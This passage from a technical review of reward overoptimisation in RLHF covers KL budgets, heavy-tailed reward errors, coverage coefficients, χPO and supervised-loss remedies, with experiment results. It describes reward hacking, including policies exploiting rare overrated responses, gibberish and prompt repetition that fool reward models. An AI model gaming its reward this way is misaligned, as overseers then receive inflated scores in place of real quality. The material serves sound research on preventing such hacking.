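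The result comes from a simple model. There is a large universe of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of these responses relevant, each with probability *p*. If *p* is 1, every comparison is useful for every prompt. If it is 0.01, only one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, and most of what the data reveal is useless there. So *p* is a crude measure of how well preferences generalise from one prompt to another. In this model, no method of using the comparisons can raise the average true reward by more than

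$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with K comes from the entropy inequality again, and the part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gives only the average reward. Any gain must come from responses that are both in the dataset and relevant to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. Even if their rewards were known exactly, a policy could do no better than choose the best one. The best of *m* draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln *m*) on average, which gives the limit.

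To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy takes a random sample of at most $e^K$ relevant responses and returns the highest-ranked one. This keeps the KL at or below K nats. The gain is about σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about √2 when M is large. Noisy labels do not change the scaling, because ranking responses by their share of wins still works well after enough comparisons.

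Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like ln(pM). A hundred times more data then adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the budget. For *p* = 0.01, the limits are:

| Comparisons | Budget (nats) | Largest possible gain | Relative penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5σ | 1 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ | 0.63 |
| 10,000,000 | 12.2 | 4.9σ | 0.50 |

The last column converts the budget into a penalty weight, β. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the optimal policy is s²/(2β²) nats from the reference policy, so β should be inversely proportional to the square root of the budget. Ten thousand times as much data justifies only halving β, so keeping β fixed as the dataset grows is less wasteful than it might seem.

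The rule describes changes better than it sets a starting point, because nobody can measure *p* for a real dataset. If *p* is 100 times smaller, the budget is 4.6 nats smaller. The size of the change is also uncertain. In the construction that proves the lower limit, gains stop growing at ln(p√(2M)), so 100 times more data adds only 2.3 nats.

The theorem also implies that true quality levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a fall. The proof of the lower limit uses an ideal reward model that gives each response its expected true reward given the data. Such a model is right on average about any policy that relies on the same data, so exceeding the budget neither improves nor reduces true quality. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than ln(pM) risks overoptimisation, but that warning is based on how real reward models behave.

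### Testing the data rule

Aouad and colleagues tested the scaling with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. The smallest proxy dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest gold score over all values of n.

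For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 99.0 per cent for ln M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. So the data rule out fast growth but hardly distinguish √ln M from ln M, because ln M only doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is close to a straight line. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, ln M was slightly ahead, at 95.4 per cent against 95.1 for √ln M. Neither difference between ln M and √ln M was statistically significant, but for the two larger proxies with clean labels, √ln M fitted significantly better.

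The results were much the same when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which weights the 8,192 responses in the same way as soft best-of-n. The scaling also held even though real gold scores were not normally distributed. For all four prompts they examined in detail, exceptionally good responses were rarer than exceptionally bad ones.

They fitted the height of the peak, though, and did not fit its position against M. The budget rule concerns that position, the value of K at which the true reward stops rising. They also increased M by adding prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones. 8,192 samples correspond to a KL of only 8 nats by the best-of-n formula.

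None of these tests trained a policy, so they don't show how PPO's use of KL affects the budget. With 100,000 comparisons and *p* = 1, the most favourable case, the budget is 12.2 nats, which assumes that all of the KL goes into finding better responses. A PPO policy that uses much of its KL on harmless changes of style could reach 12 nats long before it has learned what it can from the data, and a developer who strictly enforced the budget would stop training too soon. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences among the next things to test.

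## Heavy-tailed errors: high proxy reward at almost no KL cost

Most of the bounds on overestimation so far assume that very large errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) drop this assumption in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. If the KL divergence is tiny and the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's true reward is little or no better than the reference policy's.

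### Light and heavy tails

Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy has a proxy reward above $t$. Kwa and colleagues call the distribution heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\,\bar F(t)=\infty\quad\text{for every } a>0$$

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability that the reward exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, for example as $t^{-2}$ or $e^{-\sqrt t}$. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. A reward above 100 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the tail is $t^{-2}$, but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ if it is $e^{-t}$.

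A language model's rewards are never strictly heavy-tailed, because a limit on response length makes the number of possible responses finite, so the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count rewards as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their actual range.

### The construction

The proof builds the bad policy directly. Choose a threshold $t$ and a constant $c$ smaller than $t$. Multiply the probabilities of all responses with rewards above $t$ by the same factor, so that they add up to $c/t$, and scale down the rest to make room. The policy now earns more than $t$ with probability $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is

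$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}+\Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}$$

The second term goes to zero as $t$ grows. The first is at most $(c/t)\ln(1/\bar F(t))$, and by the definition of a heavy tail, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$. So the first term goes to zero too, while the gain in reward remains.

For a tail of $t^{-2}$ (starting at $t=1$) and $c=10$:

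| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability | KL (nats) | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 20.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 20.0 |

The rise is about 20 rather than 10 because rewards above $t$ average $2t$ in this distribution. A larger $c$ gives a larger rise. With $c$ = 1,000 and $t$ = 100 million, the average reward rises by 2,000 at a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats.

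This is impossible when rewards have light tails. With $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the same change to the probabilities has a KL divergence of 10 nats if the probability of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, and about 50,000 nats if rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

A language model could in principle implement this policy exactly, even though it generates responses one token at a time, because any distribution over complete responses corresponds to a set of next-token probabilities.

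If the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy 0.01 nats from the reference policy can raise its average by at most about 0.15, while the proxy reward in the example rises by 20. Reading the policy's responses would not reveal much, because 999 in 1,000 are ordinary and someone who read 100 would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual. If the true reward instead has a heavy lower tail, its average could fall a long way, because a response that appears once in 1,000 times might be disastrous.

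The earlier lower bound on the true reward also fails here, because its proof has to rescale a set of weights whose total is now infinite. The penalised objective has no maximum for any value of β. If the errors have a tail of $t^{-2}$ but never exceed 10,000, the lower bound holds, but its constant is about 9,982 at β = 1, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

### What light tails guarantee, and what they do not

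Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true reward of the optimal policy rises without limit as β falls towards zero if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, the proxy reward is their sum, and the true reward has no upper limit.

The printed proof is circular, because one step assumes that the true reward becomes infinite. But the result follows quickly from the formula for the optimal policy, which weights each response by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. This weight is the product of a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. If the true reward and the error are independent, the policy shifts towards high true rewards exactly as it would without the error. For example, if both are standard normal, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 raises each by 2, at a KL divergence of 4 nats. The theorem needs tails lighter than every exponential, such as those of the normal distribution.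 With a tail of $e^{-t}$, the objective has no maximum once β is below 1.

The distinction between light and heavy tails also matters outside KL regularisation. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that accepts any response with a proxy reward above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does when n is large. They again assume that error and true reward are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the reference level, because nearly every accepted response scores highly because of a huge error. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true reward keeps rising with the threshold.

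El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. They estimate that even a measure that has a 0.9 correlation with the goal can be counterproductive when used to select a group smaller than roughly the top half.

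Independence is the weak point in the positive theorem, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. In one of their examples, the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is normal at every level of quality and averages zero, yet selecting for a high proxy reward no longer raises the true reward without limit. (They give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the top scores come from the best responses within that range.)

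Some kinds of dependence between the goal and the error do no harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a goal and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher proxy reward keeps improving the goal. Without that condition, selection can lower the goal. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the expected value of the goal by 0.25. A lighter tail is also not always safer when the two are dependent. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, the goal falls to its minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter.

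Differences in spread are enough to cause overoptimisation. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse best-of-n on problems with right and wrong answers in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, and correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers vary more. As n grows, accuracy improves at first but eventually falls to zero, because the highest scores belong to wrong answers. If correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, then by their approximation the best wrong answer starts to outscore the best correct one at about seven samples.

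A KL penalty has the same problem. If half of the reference policy's answers are correct and the scores are as above, the optimal policy is correct 60 per cent of the time at β = 1.25, 38 per cent at β = 0.5 and 0.2 per cent at β = 0.25, so overoptimisation occurs even though the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured is more likely due to dependence between error and quality, though they cannot rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

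### What the measurements show

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the sampled responses looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. For random tokens, the OpenAssistant scores also looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The sampled responses matter most for the theorem, because no sensible reference policy generates random tokens.

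These are the tails of the proxy reward, not of the error, which nobody can observe directly. But a heavy-tailed error would usually make the proxy reward heavy-tailed too, unless an equally heavy-tailed true reward cancelled it.

A sample of 16,000 responses is unlikely to include any much rarer than 1 in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for Llama's responses. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that gave this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy and gain only 0.026 in average reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead give only the highest-scoring 1 in about 630,000 of Llama's responses. At β = 0.05, always giving the sequence found by the search would raise the average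 reward by 2.6 points but incur a KL penalty of 67.

Later work mostly agrees that the upper tails are light:

- *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that scores from three reward models formed two overlapping normal distributions with different means and variances.
- *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that a normal curve fits the top 20 per cent of scores well, even where the rest of the distribution is irregular.
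- The gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined, with their shortage of exceptionally good responses, fit the same pattern.

All of this evidence comes from ordinary samples, which cannot show how a reward model scores responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of language models' output. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to raise its tail index, a standard measure of heaviness, by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 also looked strongly heavy-tailed, but the tails were light when Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a tail distribution nor checked that their estimates were stable.

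*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy-tailed" in a different sense. It adjusts best-of-n to each prompt and recommends more pessimism for heavy-tailed prompts, meaning those for which many responses score close to 1. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot produce the effect that Kwa and colleagues describe.

Stronger searches have since found larger errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that a leading reward model gave nonsense text average scores of 34 and 44, compared with 17 for GPT-5's answers. If that text is about as improbable as Kwa and colleagues' sequence, a penalty at β = 0.05 would still outweigh the gain. The exploits in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) may be harder for the penalty to prevent. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, and another to responses without punctuation. A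 language model is far more likely to write these than random tokens, so shifting the policy towards them adds much less KL.

### Would training find the bad policy?

The theorem proves that a bad policy exists, but it doesn't show that PPO will reach it. Kwa and colleagues describe such policies as one of several families that score well. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case the true reward could grow too.

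Kwa and colleagues are more worried about methods that hold KL divergence at a fixed value, such as the adaptive β that Ziegler and colleagues used. In their argument, a policy can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. With KL fixed, making the exploits more extreme means making them less frequent or lowering the quality of everything else. Once exploits supply most of the average proxy reward, lowering quality reduces that reward less than making exploits less frequent does. They therefore expect the true reward to end up near the reference policy's level, but the argument is informal and they did not test it by training a policy.

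PPO can reinforce only the responses it samples, so the rarity of extreme rewards gives some protection. In the example with a tail of $t^{-2}$, a run of a million responses has about a 1 per cent chance of including a reward above 10,000. But the highest reward in that run would typically be around 1,000, and at that threshold the construction needs only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. If the tail is heavy, training can therefore get a large gain in proxy reward with little KL divergence, without finding the rarest responses.

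In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to test the effect of heavy-tailed rewards. They made the tail heavier by raising the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy.

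With a penalty on Rényi divergence, the score rose and then levelled off. Order-2 Rényi divergence is closely related to chi-squared divergence, because it takes the log of the average probability ratio, whereas KL divergence averages the logs. The policy in the table's third row has a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence bounds the average proxy reward for a class of heavy tails that includes $e^{-\sqrt t}$. The class does not include power laws, and for a tail of $t^{-1.5}$ the construction makes even the order-2 divergence vanish.

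The experiment shows that heavy-tailed rewards can make a KL penalty fail in practice, but it is weaker evidence that Rényi divergence is the better choice. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. They saw a similar pattern without reshaping the rewards when they rewarded a policy for fooling a reward model with nonsense text.

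### Clipping and bounding rewards

The simplest remedy is to limit the reward for each response. If no reward can exceed 5, a response that appears once in 1,000 times can add at most 0.005 to the average, and the construction fails. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting only the average reward makes things worse, because a policy can reach the limit with a few extreme responses, and the objective then favours reducing its KL divergence to almost zero.

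Bounding the reward does not stop ordinary overoptimisation. In the earlier example, a worthless one-in-a-million response had a score of 10. If its score were only 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would still give that response more than 99 per cent of the time.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of limiting rewards when training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. A fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking, as did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1. Their preferred method replaces the reward with the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats one from the reference policy. This probability is always between 0 and 1 and levels off gradually as the score rises. After one pass through the data, the policy trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 71 per cent against the supervised model, compared with 0.1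 per cent for the policy trained on unmodified rewards.

Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their mean did not help, and the resulting policy won none of its comparisons. This may be because the limits can rise with the scores as the policy learns to exploit the reward model. Fu and colleagues attribute much of their method's benefit to more stable training of PPO's value model, and the benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value model. They did not measure whether the original rewards were heavy-tailed, so the results support bounding rewards but do not show that heavy tails caused the failure.

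Bounding the reward is less suitable where the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares and whose reward is its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. They expect heavy-tailed errors to become more likely as developers train on rewards from sources other than today's reward models.

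## Coverage: what an average of log-ratios misses

Bounding the rewards prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but the KL penalty can still be a poor measure of how far to trust a policy's scores, partly because it is an average of the logarithm of the probability ratio. Offline reinforcement learning theory usually uses the average of the ratio itself.

### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient of a policy is the average ratio over its own responses:

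$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and larger for every other policy, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. With the earlier responses A and B, whose reference probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the coefficient is 25.3 for a policy that gives each response half the time and 100 for one that always gives B.

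Chi-squared divergence is the same quantity on a different scale. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues define it as half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ over the reference policy's responses, so the coefficient equals 1 plus twice the divergence. Other papers leave out the factor of one half.

The coefficient matters because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow. Let $e$ be the error on a response, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

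$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e|=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}\cdot\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e(y)^2}=\sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If ε is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.2 for a policy with a coefficient of 4 and at most 1 for one with a coefficient of 100. Since comparisons reveal only reward gaps, Huang and colleagues apply the inequality, with the same coefficient, to the gap between a policy's response and a reference response.

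If no response is drawn twice, best-of-n has a coverage coefficient of n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. The bound on its average error therefore grows like √n·ε, as its regret bound does.

### Why squared error suits a fitted reward model

If the class of reward models contains the true reward, maximum likelihood training shrinks the mean squared error on the data in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of comparisons. But the KL bound requires a limit on the average of $e^{(\hat r-r)/\beta}$, which a small mean squared error does not provide.

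The earlier reward model is right about everything except a one-in-a-million response, which it overrates by 10. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, yet the constant in the KL bound at β = 0.05 is 9.3, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The coverage bound limits the average error to 0.02 for any policy with a coverage coefficient of 4. For the policy that always gives the overrated response, the coefficient is a million and the limit is 10, which equals the policy's actual error.

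The two measures can disagree enormously about the same policy. Here are two policies with the same KL divergence, with ε = 0.1:

| Change from the reference policy | KL (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Limit on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the responses go from 50% to 77% of output | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.11 |
| One response goes from a probability of 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 | 0.15 | 100,001 | 32 |

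Two policies can receive the same KL penalty even though one favours responses that are common in the data and the other relies on a response that would appear about once in a billion labelled samples. KL divergence can never exceed the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, so good coverage implies a small KL divergence, but the converse does not hold.

### One good policy or every policy

Suppose we want the trained policy to do nearly as well as some good policy π\*. If a method simply maximises the proxy reward, a single large overestimate can ruin the result, as in Buckman and colleagues' bound. The method's guarantee therefore depends on the worst-covered policy that training could return, a condition called all-policy concentrability. Pessimistic algorithms are designed to need only single-policy concentrability, which concerns the coverage of π\* alone.

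A chi-squared penalty achieves this by growing faster than the possible error. If training subtracts $(\beta/2)C^\pi$ from the proxy reward, the error that remains after the penalty is at most

$$\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon-\frac{\beta}{2}C^\pi\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

whatever the policy's coverage. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.05. A policy with a coefficient of 100 could have an average error of 1, but its penalty is 5. For the second policy in the table, the KL penalty at the same β is only 0.015, while the average error could be 32. The chi-squared penalty also discounts π\* itself, by $(\beta/2)C^{\pi^*}$, so a large β can make the algorithm too cautious.

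Zhu and colleagues had already shown that maximising a fitted reward can fail even when the data cover a good policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) warns that errors could still grow exponentially in methods that keep the reverse KL small. It conjectures, without proof, that covering one good policy is not enough for these methods.

KL regularisation is still compatible with a single-policy guarantee. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) obtains one by adding a separate form of pessimism to a KL-regularised objective. The number of samples required grows like 1/(shortfall) instead of the usual 1/(shortfall)². But this shortfall is measured on the true reward minus the KL penalty, not on the true reward alone.

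### From DPO to χPO

Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared penalty into a small change to DPO, called χPO. Let $z$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. In place of DPO's implied reward, $\beta\ln z$, χPO uses

$$\beta\,(z+\ln z)$$

and also clips the gaps between implied rewards. The logarithm remains because the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and then the reward can no longer be recovered from the policy. The method therefore penalises both divergences.

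If a response becomes z = 1,000 times as common, $\ln z$ is 6.9 and $z+\ln z$ is 1,006.9. At β = 0.05, the implied reward is 0.35 under DPO and 50 under χPO, so the same change requires far more evidence under χPO. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal χPO policy never makes a response more than 1 + R/β times as common. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 21, compared with e²⁰, or about 485 million, for a KL penalty.

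The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies the following for every comparison policy π\*:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^*}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}$$

$J$ is the average true reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies training can choose from, $V$ limits the gaps between implied rewards, and ≲ hides constant factors. The theorem assumes that these policies include the optimal one for the penalised objective. The second term accounts for performance lost to excessive caution, and the third for performance lost to overoptimisation. With the best β for π\*, only the first term remains. Training then needs 50 times as many comparisons to come equally close to a policy with a coefficient of 100 as to one with a coefficient of 2.

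This choice of β depends on the coverage of π\*, which is unknown in advance. Setting β proportional to 1/√n avoids having to know the coverage, but the shortfall then grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ rather than its square root.

The theorem's constants are too large to give a useful guarantee for a real training run. For R = 1 and $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$ = 10, a very small value for a language model, the proof's bound on the mean squared error falls below 1 only after about 70,000 comparisons. The exponential factors come from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is much better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, so the labels contain little information about how much better it is. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee for general preferences, which may be cyclic.

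### A case where the KL penalty fails

Their counterexample for KL regularisation has four responses. With n = 1,000 comparisons, the details are:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Common and bad | 0.499 | 0 |

There is about a 13.5 per cent chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The only two reward models available agree on the common responses and disagree on which rare one deserves a score of 1, so fitting may select the wrong model. No algorithm can then find the good rare response, but it should at least match the safe one. Solving for the optimal policies under the wrong reward model gives:

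| β | Bad rare response, KL (%) | True reward, KL | Bad rare response, χPO (%) | True reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.7 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.145 | 3.0 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the safe response 4 per cent of the time, down from 50, even though it was the best response in the data. Huang and colleagues connect this with several researchers' observation that DPO often lowers the probability of the responses people preferred.

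A well-chosen KL weight β does almost as well as χPO on this prompt, so the example alone does not show that every β fails. The full proof adds a second prompt, on which one response is slightly better than the rest. Any β large enough to avoid the error on the first prompt gives the better response at most two-thirds of the time on the second. No single β works well on both prompts, and even with the best β, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/ln n. Increasing the number of comparisons n from a thousand to a million halves 1/ln n, but it reduces χPO's 1/√n by a factor of about 32.

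### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against those in the dataset. The win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
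| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is not significant. χPO's advantage appears when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker, both of which encourage overoptimisation. χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from stronger regularisation overall. The experiment did not include DPO with a β above 0.05.

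The results are weaker evidence for chi-squared divergence than they first appear. Large probability ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues searched over variants that replace $z$ with a power of $z$ and reduce the weight on the logarithm. According to the appendix, five of the six settings used $z^{1/4}$, which corresponds to a weaker divergence, and four of those five also used a weight of only 0.1 on the logarithm. In those four, making a response 1,000 times as common raises its implied reward by 5.3β, compared with 6.9β for DPO and about 1,006β for χPO as defined in the theorem. The team calls χPO "practical" in the preprint but a "theoretical algorithm" in the conference version.

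### Is a supervised loss enough?

A simpler remedy is to add a supervised loss to DPO that trains the policy to imitate responses from the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, argue that this loss is a form of pessimism. They begin with a KL-regularised contest in which the policy maximises its reward while an adversary picks a reward model that fits the comparisons but gives the policy a low score. If it doesn't matter whether the policy or the adversary chooses first, the problem reduces to minimising the DPO loss plus a multiple of the supervised loss.

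Rafailov and colleagues described how DPO can fit the comparisons while moving probability to responses that nobody has judged. Imitating the preferred responses with a supervised loss addresses this problem. Liu and colleagues point out that changing β in DPO only changes how strongly each comparison affects training, whereas the supervised loss changes the direction in which the policy moves.

Their theorem also requires coverage of only one good policy, but it uses a different coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the largest ratio, over all reward models in the class, of the average error on the policy's responses to the root-mean-square error on the data. It can be small even for responses that never appear in the data, as long as no reward model in the class is accurate on the data but badly wrong about those responses.

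The guarantee for the original contest holds for general reward models, but the step to the practical loss requires a convexity condition. For any two reward models in the class, the class must contain a third that, against every policy, does at least as well for the adversary as their average. Linear reward models satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging the outputs of two networks may give a function that no network of that size can produce.

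Huang and colleagues show that the result can fail without convexity. In their counterexample, the two reward models lead to policies that assign the same probabilities to the common responses and differ only on the two rare ones. The supervised loss is the same for both policies, so no weight on it can favour the right one. This theorem is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about which assumption is more realistic. Huang and colleagues call convexity "unrealistic" for language models, but the counterexample's class of only two reward models is unrealistic too, and a large network may be able to approximate many of the averages that convexity requires.

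The experiments are inconclusive. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with and without the supervised loss. GPT-4 preferred the responses of the version trained with it in 56 per cent of comparisons for one model and 54 per cent for the other. With 150 comparisons for each model, neither result is clearly different from 50 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that GPT-4 also judges, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2 to 23.3 per cent for one model and from 15.4 to 15.5 for the other. The new method also kept the preferred responses more probable than DPO did, but a supervised loss on those responses directly encourages this.

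### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) arrives at chi-squared divergence without assuming the proxy is a reward model fitted to comparisons. It requires only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

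The argument is again Cauchy–Schwarz. On the reference policy's responses, with both rewards in standard deviations from their means, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². The average remainder under another policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C^\pi-1)}$, so

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{gain in proxy reward}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C^\pi-1)}\Big)$$

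For ρ = 0.8 and a coefficient of 2, the proxy reward must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement. The largest possible rise for such a policy is 1 standard deviation, which guarantees a gain of 0.5 in true reward. The right penalty shrinks as the correlation improves and is zero when the correlation is perfect, as a pessimistic discount should be. Calculating the penalty requires the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, which is usually unknown.

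Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach on RLHF, a small grid world and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing. In the RLHF test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. These are the medians over five runs at the best penalty weight:

| RLHF policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

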